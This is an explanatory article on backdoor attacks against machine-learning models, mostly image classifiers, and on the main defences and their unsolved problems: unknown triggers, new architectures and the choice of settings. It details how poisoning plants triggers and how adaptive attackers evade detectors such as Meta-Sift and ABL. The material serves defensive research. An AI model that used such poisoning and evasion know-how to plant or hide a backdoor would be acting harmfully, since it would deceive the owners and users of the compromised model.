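# Unsolved problems in backdoor defence: new architectures, unknown triggers and the choice of settings

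## What a backdoor is, and the three problems defences have not solved

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Some researchers call it a trojan. The attacker usually plants it by tampering with the training data, but someone who can edit the finished model can also plant it directly. Researchers have published well over a hundred defences since 2018. Many work in the setting where they were developed but fail when the model, the trigger or the dataset changes.

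### A stop sign and a yellow sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2017), one of the papers that opened the field. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took 8,612 images of US road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and trained a neural network to recognise them. Acting as attackers, they then pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set.

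Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the total error on the training set small. That total now included errors on both the unaltered images and the doctored ones. Keeping both small produced a network that classified ordinary road signs about as well as before but labelled most stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. To check that the attack did not depend on digital editing, the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

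The yellow square is the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 90.3%. Papers define ASR differently, which matters when comparing their results. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves out test images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because classifying a speed-limit sign as "speed limit" does not show that the trigger worked. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that includes the whole test set. With three equally common classes, a model that had no backdoor and made no errors would score 33% on that formula.

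Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The backdoored network scored 89.3%, and one trained without a backdoor scored 90.0%. A buyer with only the backdoored network could not have made this comparison. Accuracy was only 0.7 points lower on average, but it fell from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and rose on warning signs.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack of Gu and colleagues succeeded at a rate of 10%, which would be about 860 images in the road-sign data. Defence papers most often test rates of 1% and 5%, and 1% of the road signs is 86 images. Attacks can succeed with far less poisoning, and Guo and colleagues describe one on face recognition that passed 90% ASR with roughly one poisoned image in ten thousand.

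Relabelling stop signs as speed limits is dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that anyone who looks through the images will find the 86 mislabelled stop signs. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. The attacker would alter only speed-limit signs, so that the network learns to associate the alteration with that label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but rest on a more realistic assumption, because attackers often do not control the labels. The size of the target class also limits how many examples the attacker can poison. In CIFAR-100, a common test set of small images in 100 classes, poisoning every image of one class gives a poisoning rate of only 1%.

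A sticker is the simplest trigger. The main kinds are these:

- A patch trigger occupies a small region of the image, as the yellow square does.
- A distributed trigger covers the whole image: the attacker blends in a faint second picture, or warps the image so smoothly that people do not notice.
- A sample-specific trigger takes a different form in each input, often because a second network generates one to suit each image.
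- A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as the sunglasses or earrings that researchers have used against face recognition.
- In text, the trigger can be a word or a phrase. One early attack used "James Bond".

### What a defender may hold

The resources available to a defender depend on their role. Guo and colleagues distinguish the person who trains the model from the person who receives it. The trainer can inspect the training data and control the training process. The recipient may have the finished model with all its weights (a white-box defender), or may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs (a black-box or query-only defender). Either may also have a small set of images known to be clean. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted clean set a standard assumption of the literature. A few methods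 try to do without one. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), for example, presents a defence for someone with no access to model internals, training data or clean samples.

Researchers usually sort defences by when they act. Pre-training defences clean the data before training starts. In-training defences change how the model learns, so that poisoned examples have less effect. Post-training defences examine or repair the finished model, or screen its inputs while it runs. Nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues are post-training and 33% are in-training; purely pre-training defences are rare.

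Abad and colleagues think that balance neglects the stages where a defence can do most, since a post-training defender starts after the attack has succeeded. But there is also a practical case for concentrating on finished models. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence community's research agency, did so from the start. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original training data, so they cannot defend at the earlier stages.

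Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US network on Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. An equivalent network trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker was present.

A defence has to keep clean accuracy high and bring the attack success rate down. A leaky defence preserves the road-sign network's 89.3% clean accuracy but also leaves most of its 90.3% attack success rate. A defence is destructive if it brings the attack success rate to zero but leaves the network unable to read road signs. Either kind can look excellent to a reader who sees only one of these figures.

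### Two kinds of image model

The road-sign network was a convolutional network (CNN), the type of image model that researchers designed most defences for. A CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels in this network's first layer. It gives a high number wherever the pixels match its pattern, which might be an edge or a spot of colour. These numbers are called activations, and the map of them from one filter is called a channel. The first layer had 96 filters and so 96 channels. Each later layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's channels, and the later channels respond to large, complex shapes.

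Many CNNs also use batch normalisation. For each channel, it subtracts the mean activation and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over a batch of training images, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, the network uses stored averages instead of batch statistics. Each channel therefore has a few numbers of its own that a defender can read or change. A backdoor may occupy only some channels. In the last convolutional layer of their road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. An obvious defence is to find such neurons and switch them off.

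A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches, which are unrelated to patch triggers. Patches are commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and usually adds one extra token that gathers information for the final answer. The tokens then pass through a stack of similar blocks, each made of an attention layer and a small ordinary neural network (an MLP). For each token, the attention layer scores how relevant every token is to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the information in the tokens. The MLP then processes each token separately.

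The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research on how transformers work inside, describes each layer as reading from the stream through a linear projection and writing back by adding its result. This description is of language models, but ViTs use the same kind of block.

Defences can use different features of a CNN and a ViT. In a CNN, information from a sticker in one corner spreads across the image layer by layer, whereas a single attention layer in a ViT can carry it to every token. A standard ViT also uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token by that token's own mean and spread. It therefore lacks the per-channel averages that batch normalisation stores and some defences use.

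### The three problems

Abad and colleagues surveyed the field and ran more than 3,000 experiments, then listed nine challenges, including running time and inconsistent terminology. In their conclusion, they singled out three as critical and open: defences that do not depend on the model's architecture, defences that work against different types of trigger, and defences that are not sensitive to their hyperparameters, the numbers the user must set.

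On architecture, they worry that a defence may exploit features of one model family and so become obsolete when the field adopts another. NIST had reached a similar view some months earlier, finding that most mitigations were designed for convolutional image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. The TrojAI evidence is more mixed. Reese and colleagues report that many of the programme's detectors were robust to changes of architecture but extremely sensitive to other factors, including learning rate, model accuracy and trigger characteristics. They take this as a sign that the teams had put much of their effort into tuning for each round of the competition. The detectors' robustness may not extend to kinds of model that nobody tuned for, and Reese and colleagues still call for detectors that generalise better across architectures. *ArcGen* (2025), one attempt at this, describes a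 detector that looks for signs of a backdoor that are common to all architectures, which assumes that such signs exist.

A defence has to look for something, and whatever it looks for favours some triggers over others. *GARD* (2026) demonstrates this on models that learn from images and text together. The researchers probed a backdoored model with artificial disturbances and ranked the possible classes by how strongly each responded. The attacker's target class ranked first when the disturbance covered the whole image but 218th when it was confined to a local region, so a defender with only the local probe would have had no reason to suspect that class.

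Hyperparameters, such as thresholds, learning rates and the fraction of a network to remove, get less attention, perhaps because they look like implementation details. Abad and colleagues found that the designers of most defences set these values by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in unfamiliar cases.

A single setting can determine whether a defence catches an attack. Guo and colleagues describe a defence that splits the training images of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned if it makes up less than a set share of the class, at most 30%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A dirty-label attacker with a poisoning rate of 1% adds 500 relabelled images to the target class, where they make up half of the images. A clean-label attacker at the same rate alters every image in the class. Both shares are above the 30% maximum, even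 though only 1% of the whole training set is poisoned.

In 2021 Guo and colleagues listed "more general defences" first among their open issues. They wrote that existing methods were often tailored solutions that relied on very specific assumptions about the attacker, such as the pattern and size of the trigger, and that future methods should assume as little as possible. This is essentially the problem of unknown triggers. Their list had no separate entry for architecture or the choice of settings. CNNs were still the mainstay of computer vision at the time, so a defence that worked only on CNNs did not look especially narrow. Four years later the trigger problem was still open, and new architectures and the choice of settings were listed as open problems too.

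The three problems are also harder to solve together. A defender who knew the trigger could add it to some test images, measure the attack success rate and adjust the settings until the rate fell, even on an unfamiliar architecture. A defender with a familiar model and well-tested settings would only have to deal with the unknown trigger. Someone who downloads a ViT from a public repository has neither advantage. Without the trigger, they can't measure the attack success rate, so they can only tune the settings using clean accuracy, which the backdoor changed by just 0.7 points in the road-sign example.

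A defender can choose settings by planting a practice backdoor in a similar model and tuning the defence against it. But the defender has to guess what kind of trigger to plant, and settings that suit a yellow square on a CNN may be wrong for a faint warp on a ViT. If the defence then performs poorly, the defender cannot tell from the result which guess was wrong, because a bad setting, an unexpected trigger and an unsuitable architecture can all leave the same backdoor in place.

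## How the main defences work and what each assumes

The seven defences described here all date from before 2025, and researchers still compare new methods with them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, compares its defence with two of the seven. Abad and colleagues sort defences by what they examine: the inputs, the features (a model's internal activations for a given input) or the parameters (the model's weights). That choice determines what the defender needs to have and which backdoors the defence can miss.

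### Cleaning the training data

The later layers of an image classifier reduce each image to a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the network picks a label from that. In the road-sign example, a genuine speed-limit sign earns its label through its shape and digits, while a doctored stop sign earns the same label through the yellow square. The two groups should therefore have different feature vectors even though they share a label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

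1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector R(x) of every image and the class mean R̄.
3. Find v, the top singular vector of the centred feature vectors. This is the direction along which the class spreads out most.
4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. In every class, remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks possible.
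6. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The top singular vector tends to point towards the poison for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose poisoned images make up a share ε of a class, and their mean feature vector differs from the clean mean by Δ. The covariance of the mixed class, which describes its spread in every direction, is then

(1 − ε)·Σ_clean + ε·Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε)·ΔΔᵀ

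The first two terms are the ordinary spread within each group. The last adds spread only along Δ, the line joining the two groups, and dominates if it is large enough. Tran and colleagues proved that if neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and the squared length of Δ is at least 6σ²/ε, then some cut-off along v puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. To meet this condition, the groups must be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%, so rarer poison has to stand out more. The constant 6 is not tight, so the method may work at shorter distances.

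The defender has to supply the upper bound on poisoned images and choose a layer to take features from. In one of the original experiments, the attacker added 250 images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Even with a correct bound, the defender removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, since any of them could be the target, and so discards 3,750 images to catch at most 250. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last block of their network because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender can't choose a layer this way without already knowing which images are poisoned, though they found that many of the later layers worked, while the raw pixels did not.

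The method assumes that the trigger's effect on the features is large compared with the natural variation within the class. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and the signature survived. But their triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes, always on mislabelled images. A clean-label poisoned example also has the genuine features of its class, so it is less likely to stand out. The algebra is not specific to images, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models trained on program code.

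Meta-Sift looks for a small subset of the dataset that is almost certainly clean, rather than trying to find all the poison. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, built it because so many other defences assume the defender already has such a subset. A nearly clean subset may not be enough. In their tests, a single poisoned image among 100 disabled one detector. People can't reliably find the poison by hand either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each a set of 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 90% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed the labels. When the labels were correct, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for someone marking images at random.

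The idea behind Meta-Sift is that a model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. So the defender looks for the split of the dataset that makes this failure as bad as possible. Write B for the part used for training, L for the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and θ(B) for the model that results from training on B. The problem is to

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the examples z outside B

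B must contain the same number of images from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the dataset, where ε is an upper bound on the fraction that is poisoned. Solving for B exactly would mean training a model on every possible split. Zeng and colleagues approximate the solution by giving each example a weight between 0 and 1, roughly the likelihood that it belongs in B. A small network computes this weight from the example's loss.

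1. Train a classifier on all the data for one epoch, which is one pass through the dataset, with every weight set to 1.
2. In a second epoch, go through the data in batches. For each batch, take a trial training step with the current weights, use its effect on the splitting objective to adjust the weighting network, and then take the real step.
3. Repeat with different random seeds. Each run gives one "Sifter", a classifier with its weighting network. The standard number is five.
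4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, and have each Sifter weight a differently distorted copy.
5. Average the weights and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

The method distorts images because a clean image should keep its high weight when slightly altered. The user sets the number of images to keep, the number of Sifters, the distortions and the network that supplies the features. Zeng and colleagues found that they could keep about 5% of a dataset with confidence, which is too little to train a good model on but more than most other defences need.

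Meta-Sift makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it does assume that poisoned images differ in distribution from clean ones and are a minority in every class. The second condition can fail even when little of the dataset is poisoned. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, poisoning 1% of the dataset left the target class without a clean majority. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures also requires ε to be below one half.

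Zeng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who adds faint noise to the poisoned images so that existing Sifters score them highly. The attack failed because the defender trains new Sifters on the altered data. The evidence is good for the patch trigger they tried, which still worked about 90% of the time with the noise added. It is weak for the clean-label attack, because the noise itself disabled the backdoor, cutting its success rate from 100% to below 10%.

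### Changing how the model learns

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) replaces ordinary training and needs only the untrusted dataset. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss separately on clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images always fell faster, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs.

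Discarding whatever has a low loss early on is not enough. The curves are averages, and some poisoned images lag behind them. Some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a few stragglers can be all the attacker needs. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss as well. ABL therefore begins by holding the clean images back. Up to a chosen "turning epoch", it trains on this loss for each example:

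sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is a threshold, normally 0.5. While ℓ is above γ, training is unchanged. When ℓ drops below γ, the sign flips and the next step pushes the loss back up. For the standard classification loss, 0.5 corresponds to giving the labelled class a probability of about 61%, so the model stays near that confidence on clean images. The loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that it gets below γ despite the sign flip.

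At the turning epoch, ABL puts the 1% of examples with the lowest loss into a suspect set. From then on it minimises

(average loss on the remaining examples) − (average loss on the suspect set)

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the suspects. The suspect set is deliberately small. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, the set holds 500 images, so the model keeps learning from at least 4,500 poisoned ones. The unlearning can still work because the model learns the same link between a trigger and a class from all the poisoned images, and breaking the link on 500 of them weakens it for the rest. Li and colleagues name this dependence on one target class as the second weakness that ABL exploits. An attacker who uses several triggers with different targets gives the defender less of a common link to break.

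ABL requires the user to set the turning epoch (epoch 20 of 100 in the original experiments), the size of the suspect set and γ. It fills the suspect set even when no images are poisoned, so it does not show whether the data was poisoned. If only 50 images are poisoned, a suspect set of 500 contains at least 450 clean ones.

Li and colleagues argue that the fast-falling loss is no coincidence, because a trigger that is hard to learn takes much more poisoned data to plant. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out a slower backdoor. Two of their own nine attacks, which work on a model's internal features, somewhat delayed the fall. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* relies on a similar assumption, that a side branch of the network will absorb the poisoned examples early in training. In the paper's simulation of an attacker who knew this, the attack success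 rate was 99.84% in the main branch but only 55.59% in the side branch, so the attacker had largely succeeded in planting a backdoor that wasn't learned early.

The proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) also acts during training, but the defender does not look for poisoned examples at all. As *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) summarises it, the defender plants a backdoor of their own that overrides the attacker's. Consider the road signs again, and suppose the defender's trigger is a blue border:

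1. Choose a reversible relabelling, such as stop → warning → speed limit → stop.
2. Put the blue border on some images, relabel those by the rule, and train on them together with the untrusted data.
3. When the model is in use, add the blue border to every incoming image and reverse the relabelling on every answer.

When a stop sign has the defender's blue border, the model outputs "warning", which the defender translates back to "stop". If the sign also has the attacker's yellow square, PDB works if the blue border has the stronger effect on the output. If the yellow square has the stronger effect, the model outputs "speed limit", which the defender translates to "warning". This is still an error, but not the one the attacker wanted.

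PDB assumes only that the defender's trigger influences the model more strongly than the attacker's. The defender has the advantage of controlling the training, and can make their trigger as conspicuous as they like and keep it secret. But they must choose its form and size, the relabelling rule and how many images carry it, and they must keep adding it to inputs for as long as the model is in use. A trigger strong enough to override an unknown one may also cover part of the image that the model needs.

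### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who receives a finished model cannot use ABL or PDB, but they can search the model for a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed the search that later trigger-inversion methods build on. They treat a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular label. Making a network label an arbitrary road sign "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the image. If the network has a backdoor to that label, a change the size of a Post-it is enough for any sign.

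Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives the strength from 0 to 1 with which the pattern replaces that pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a class t. Using a set of clean images, search by gradient descent for the m and Δ that minimise (loss when the model should answer t) + λ · (total size of m). The first term makes the trigger work on all the images, and the second keeps it small.
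2. Repeat for every class.
3. Compare the mask sizes. If one is abnormally small, treat its class as the attacker's target and its mask and pattern as the trigger.

The defender measures how far each class's mask size lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median, rescaled to match a standard deviation). This distance is the anomaly index. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual rule of flagging an index above 2. According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), a value above 2 means a 95% chance that the model is an outlier. This overstates the evidence, because if the mask sizes of ordinary classes followed a normal distribution, about 5% of those classes would have an index above 2, half of them because their masks were small. A model with 43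 classes, as in a widely used set of German road signs, would then have about one suspiciously small mask by chance.

Once the defender has a trigger, they can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. They can also prune the neurons it activates, or reject inputs that activate those neurons.

Wang and colleagues state their central assumption as a chain of two inequalities:

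smallest change that sends every image to t ≤ size of the trigger ≪ smallest change for any other class

The first inequality holds automatically if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is itself such a change. The second assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger. If the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, its mask covers the whole picture, and the first inequality no longer guarantees a small mask. A trigger may not fit the formula at all. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that these inversion methods look for a fixed pattern in the pixels and miss triggers such as a change of artistic style.

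The outlier test also requires that most classes are not targets. If the attacker links many classes to triggers, small masks become normal and none is an outlier. The user sets the value of λ, the learning rate and length of the search, the share of images a candidate trigger must convert, and the threshold on the anomaly index. Computation grows with the number of classes because each needs its own search.

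### Repairing the weights

If the backdoor occupies particular channels, the defender can remove them without knowing the trigger. An early method, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the rest a little further. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), tests neurons by disturbing them.

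A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds a bias b and passes the result through a non-linear function. Wu and Wang replaced w by (1 + δ)w and b by (1 + ξ)b, with a separate small δ and ξ for each neuron, and searched for the values that most reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. They compared one clean network with two that had backdoors. The backdoored networks failed under smaller changes, and they assigned most of the images they misclassified to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images, but that slightly enlarging its weights or bias can activate it.

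ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and looks for masks that minimise

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

The maximum runs over all disturbances δ and ξ within a fixed budget. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second rewards a network that stays accurate under the worst disturbance. In practice:

1. Start with every mask at 1.
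2. Take a batch of clean images, choose random disturbances and move them one step in the most harmful direction.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce the objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the masks settle.
5. Set the weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold to zero. Restore the others to full strength.

ResNet-18, a common CNN, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask, so a few hundred clean images can be enough to learn the mask. Batch normalisation cancels any disturbance that multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor, so Wu and Wang disturb and mask the learned scale and shift of each channel instead. This version of ANP is written for networks with batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers do not use.

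ANP requires the user to set α, the disturbance budget, the learning rate and the pruning threshold. It assumes that the backdoor sits in a limited number of neurons and that these are more sensitive than the neurons used for the ordinary task. It assumes nothing about the trigger's appearance.

Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) makes a related assumption and needs no images at all. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. For channel k it is the smallest number C with

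|F_k(x) − F_k(x′)| ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where F_k is the channel's output. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) reports a strong correlation between this constant and the amount by which a trigger changes a channel. A faint trigger can only have a large effect through a channel that reacts strongly to small changes.

CLP estimates the constant for each channel from the weights. In each layer, it prunes the channels whose constant is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, where u is the only number the defender has to set. It is the only one of the seven defences that someone with a downloaded model and no data can run, but without data they can't check how a given u affects clean accuracy. CLP's assumption that a backdoor relies on unusually sensitive channels is also less likely to hold for a large, high-contrast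 trigger, which changes the input enough to work without them.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) keeps all the channels and retrains them. The obvious way to retrain is to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue training it on some clean images. The trouble is that clean images never contain the trigger, so a model can fit them perfectly and keep its backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) adds a second signal, taken from a copy of the model:

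1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on clean images. This is the teacher.
2. Run clean images through the teacher and through the original model, the student.
3. At several layers, combine all the channels into one "attention map" by adding up their squared activations at each position. The map is large where the network responds strongly.
4. Train the student to minimise (ordinary loss on the clean images) + β · (difference between the student's and the teacher's maps).

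"Attention" here means a summary of where in the image a CNN's activations are strong, and is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. NAD assumes that fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher, since otherwise the student will copy it, and that the backdoor affects the attention maps. A sticker in one corner plausibly affects them, because a network that is sensitive to the sticker has strong activations there. This is less clear for a pattern spread evenly over the image. The user sets β, the layers to compare, and the length and learning rate of both rounds of training.

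In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider NAD's comparison too narrow because it matches each of the student's attention maps only with the teacher's corresponding map. Their successor to NAD also matches the relations among the maps, but the student still learns from a fine-tuned teacher.

### Side effects of a backdoor

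The table sets out the seven defences, with ANP and CLP together as channel pruning.

| Defence | What it reads | What it counts on | What the user must set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Features of the untrusted training data, in a model trained on that data | Poisoned examples form a distinct minority in the feature space of their class | Upper bound on poisoned examples; layer |
| Meta-Sift | Loss of each training example | A model trained on clean data does badly on the poison; poison is a minority in every class | Number of images to keep; number of Sifters; distortions; feature network |
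| ABL | Loss of each training example over time | The model learns the trigger early; one target class | Loss threshold γ; turning epoch; size of the suspect set |
| PDB | Nothing about the attacker's backdoor; it needs control of training and of later inputs | The defender's trigger overpowers the attacker's | Form and size of the defensive trigger; relabelling rule; share of images that carry it |
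| Neural Cleanse | The model's outputs and gradients on clean images | A small, fixed trigger that works on any image; few target classes | Weight λ; search length and learning rate; required success; anomaly threshold |
| Channel pruning (ANP, CLP) | ANP: neurons' response to disturbance, on clean images. CLP: weights only | The backdoor occupies a few unusually sensitive channels | ANP: α, disturbance budget, learning rate, pruning threshold. CLP: u |
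| NAD | Activation maps on clean images | Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor in the teacher; the backdoor alters the maps | Weight β; layers; length and learning rate of training |

Apart from PDB's, the entries in the third column mostly describe side effects of backdoors. A backdoor is a link between a trigger and an output, and that definition doesn't require a separate cluster of features, a loss that falls early, a small mask or a sensitive channel. These tend to appear when a particular kind of network learns a particular kind of trigger by ordinary training, and they can weaken or vanish when the network, the trigger or the training method changes.

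There is direct evidence that architecture, trigger and training each affect the traces that defences look for. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) compares the same attack on the same dataset in two CNNs of one family. Poisoned examples separate from clean ones much more strongly in a standard ResNet-18 than in a smaller ResNet-20, so a defence that inspects features has a weaker signal in the ResNet-20. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image leave confusing traces in the features, which would explain why Spectral Signatures identified small patches better in their comparison. The attacker who suppressed early learning in the side branch did so by changing the training objective. PDB is less exposed because it does not look for traces, but which of two triggers the model follows also depends on training.

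A defender who chains methods together relies on the assumptions of every method. For example, someone with no trusted data might use Meta-Sift to select clean images and then use those images to repair the model with ANP. The repair works only if poisoned images were a minority in every class and the backdoor sits in a few sensitive channels. If the defender instead runs two detectors side by side, one may catch a backdoor that the other misses, but there will be more false alarms.

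*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, observes that when a defence relies on one assumption, attackers soon design an attack that breaks it. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* recommends one response, which is to make poisoned examples stand out deliberately instead of hoping they will do so by themselves. In confusion training, the defender adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The random labels destroy the model's ability to recognise ordinary objects, but they leave the link between trigger and target class intact because none of those images contains the trigger. The defender therefore suspects the training examples whose labels the confused model still predicts correctly. The method requires a supply of images that are known to be clean.

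## How defences fared outside the settings they were built for

Designers choose the models, triggers and datasets used to test their own defences. In a study published in November 2025, Abad and colleagues ran the same tests on 16 defences, including all those described above except channel pruning.

### What designers usually test

The 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed came from nine leading AI and security conferences. Designers typically tested their defence on three datasets, one to three types of model and one to five attacks. ResNets were the most common models and CIFAR-10 the most common dataset. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% of defences were evaluated only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the typical use of three datasets, so the figure may be the share of defences that used at least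 one of the two.

The attacks were old as well. The two most common are from 2017, and the newest of the top five is from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor around it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

Many papers also omit either attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy (CA), though readers need both. At security conferences, about 80% of papers reported ASR but only 39% reported CA. At AI conferences, the shares were 65% and 48%. Part of the gap is justified, because a detector that only flags a suspicious model doesn't change its accuracy.

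Only about 5% of papers reported running time, but three of the defences, including the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), did not finish on the largest dataset within the ten hours allowed.

### The experiments, and which attacks worked

Abad and colleagues used three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained three CNNs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and attacked them in five ways:

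- BadNets adds a fixed patch.
- Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.
- AdvDoor adds a single noise pattern, computed so that it misleads the model on any image.
- Narcissus is the only clean-label attack of the five.

The poisoning rates were 0, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Every defence ran with the default hyperparameters in its official code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

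A low ASR is evidence that a defence works only if the attack succeeds without it. With no defence, the clean-label attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, stayed below an average ASR of 6% on every model trained on MNIST. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor stayed below 0.1% and Narcissus below 2%, while BadNets reached 80–83%, Blended 85–91% and WaNet 48–68%. All five attacks had a substantial effect only on CIFAR-100, so the experiments' evidence on defending against clean-label poisoning comes from that dataset alone.

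The failure of Narcissus on ImageNet-1K is probably weak evidence about large datasets in general. Poisoning a whole class in that dataset alters only 0.1% of the images. *Narcissus* (2022), the paper that introduced the attack, reports that 0.05% can be enough. Zeng and colleagues found that the attack almost always worked on ten-class subsets of ImageNet, where they altered a tenth of the target class.

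### Results by architecture

Trap and Replace is the defence whose results differed most between architectures. The defender trains the network to reconstruct each image as well as classify it, which tends to confine the backdoor to the last few layers, known as the head. The defender then discards the head and trains a new one on clean images. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average ASR from 75% to about 7% on DenseNet-121, but only from 77% to about 51% on ViT-B/16.

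Abad and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the method was tuned for CNNs. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) did test it only on a small WideResNet and a ResNet-34, both of which are CNNs. But Abad and colleagues also describe its results as unstable on every model except DenseNet-121, including two other CNNs. One of these, ResNet-18, is much more similar to the networks in the original tests than DenseNet-121 is.

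The cause may be where the defender cuts the network. On a WideResNet with 14 layers, Wang and colleagues tried three cuts against four attacks:

| Layers in the head | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96–100% | about 88% |
| 3 (their default) | 1–13% | 80–84% |
| 5 | 0.4–14% | 74–77% |

If the head is too small, the backdoor stays in the part of the network that the defender keeps, and if it is too large, there are too few clean images to retrain it well. ViT-B/16 has 12 transformer blocks, and knowing where to cut a CNN is little help in deciding how many of them to replace. The 51% could therefore be due to a poor choice of head size rather than to attention layers.

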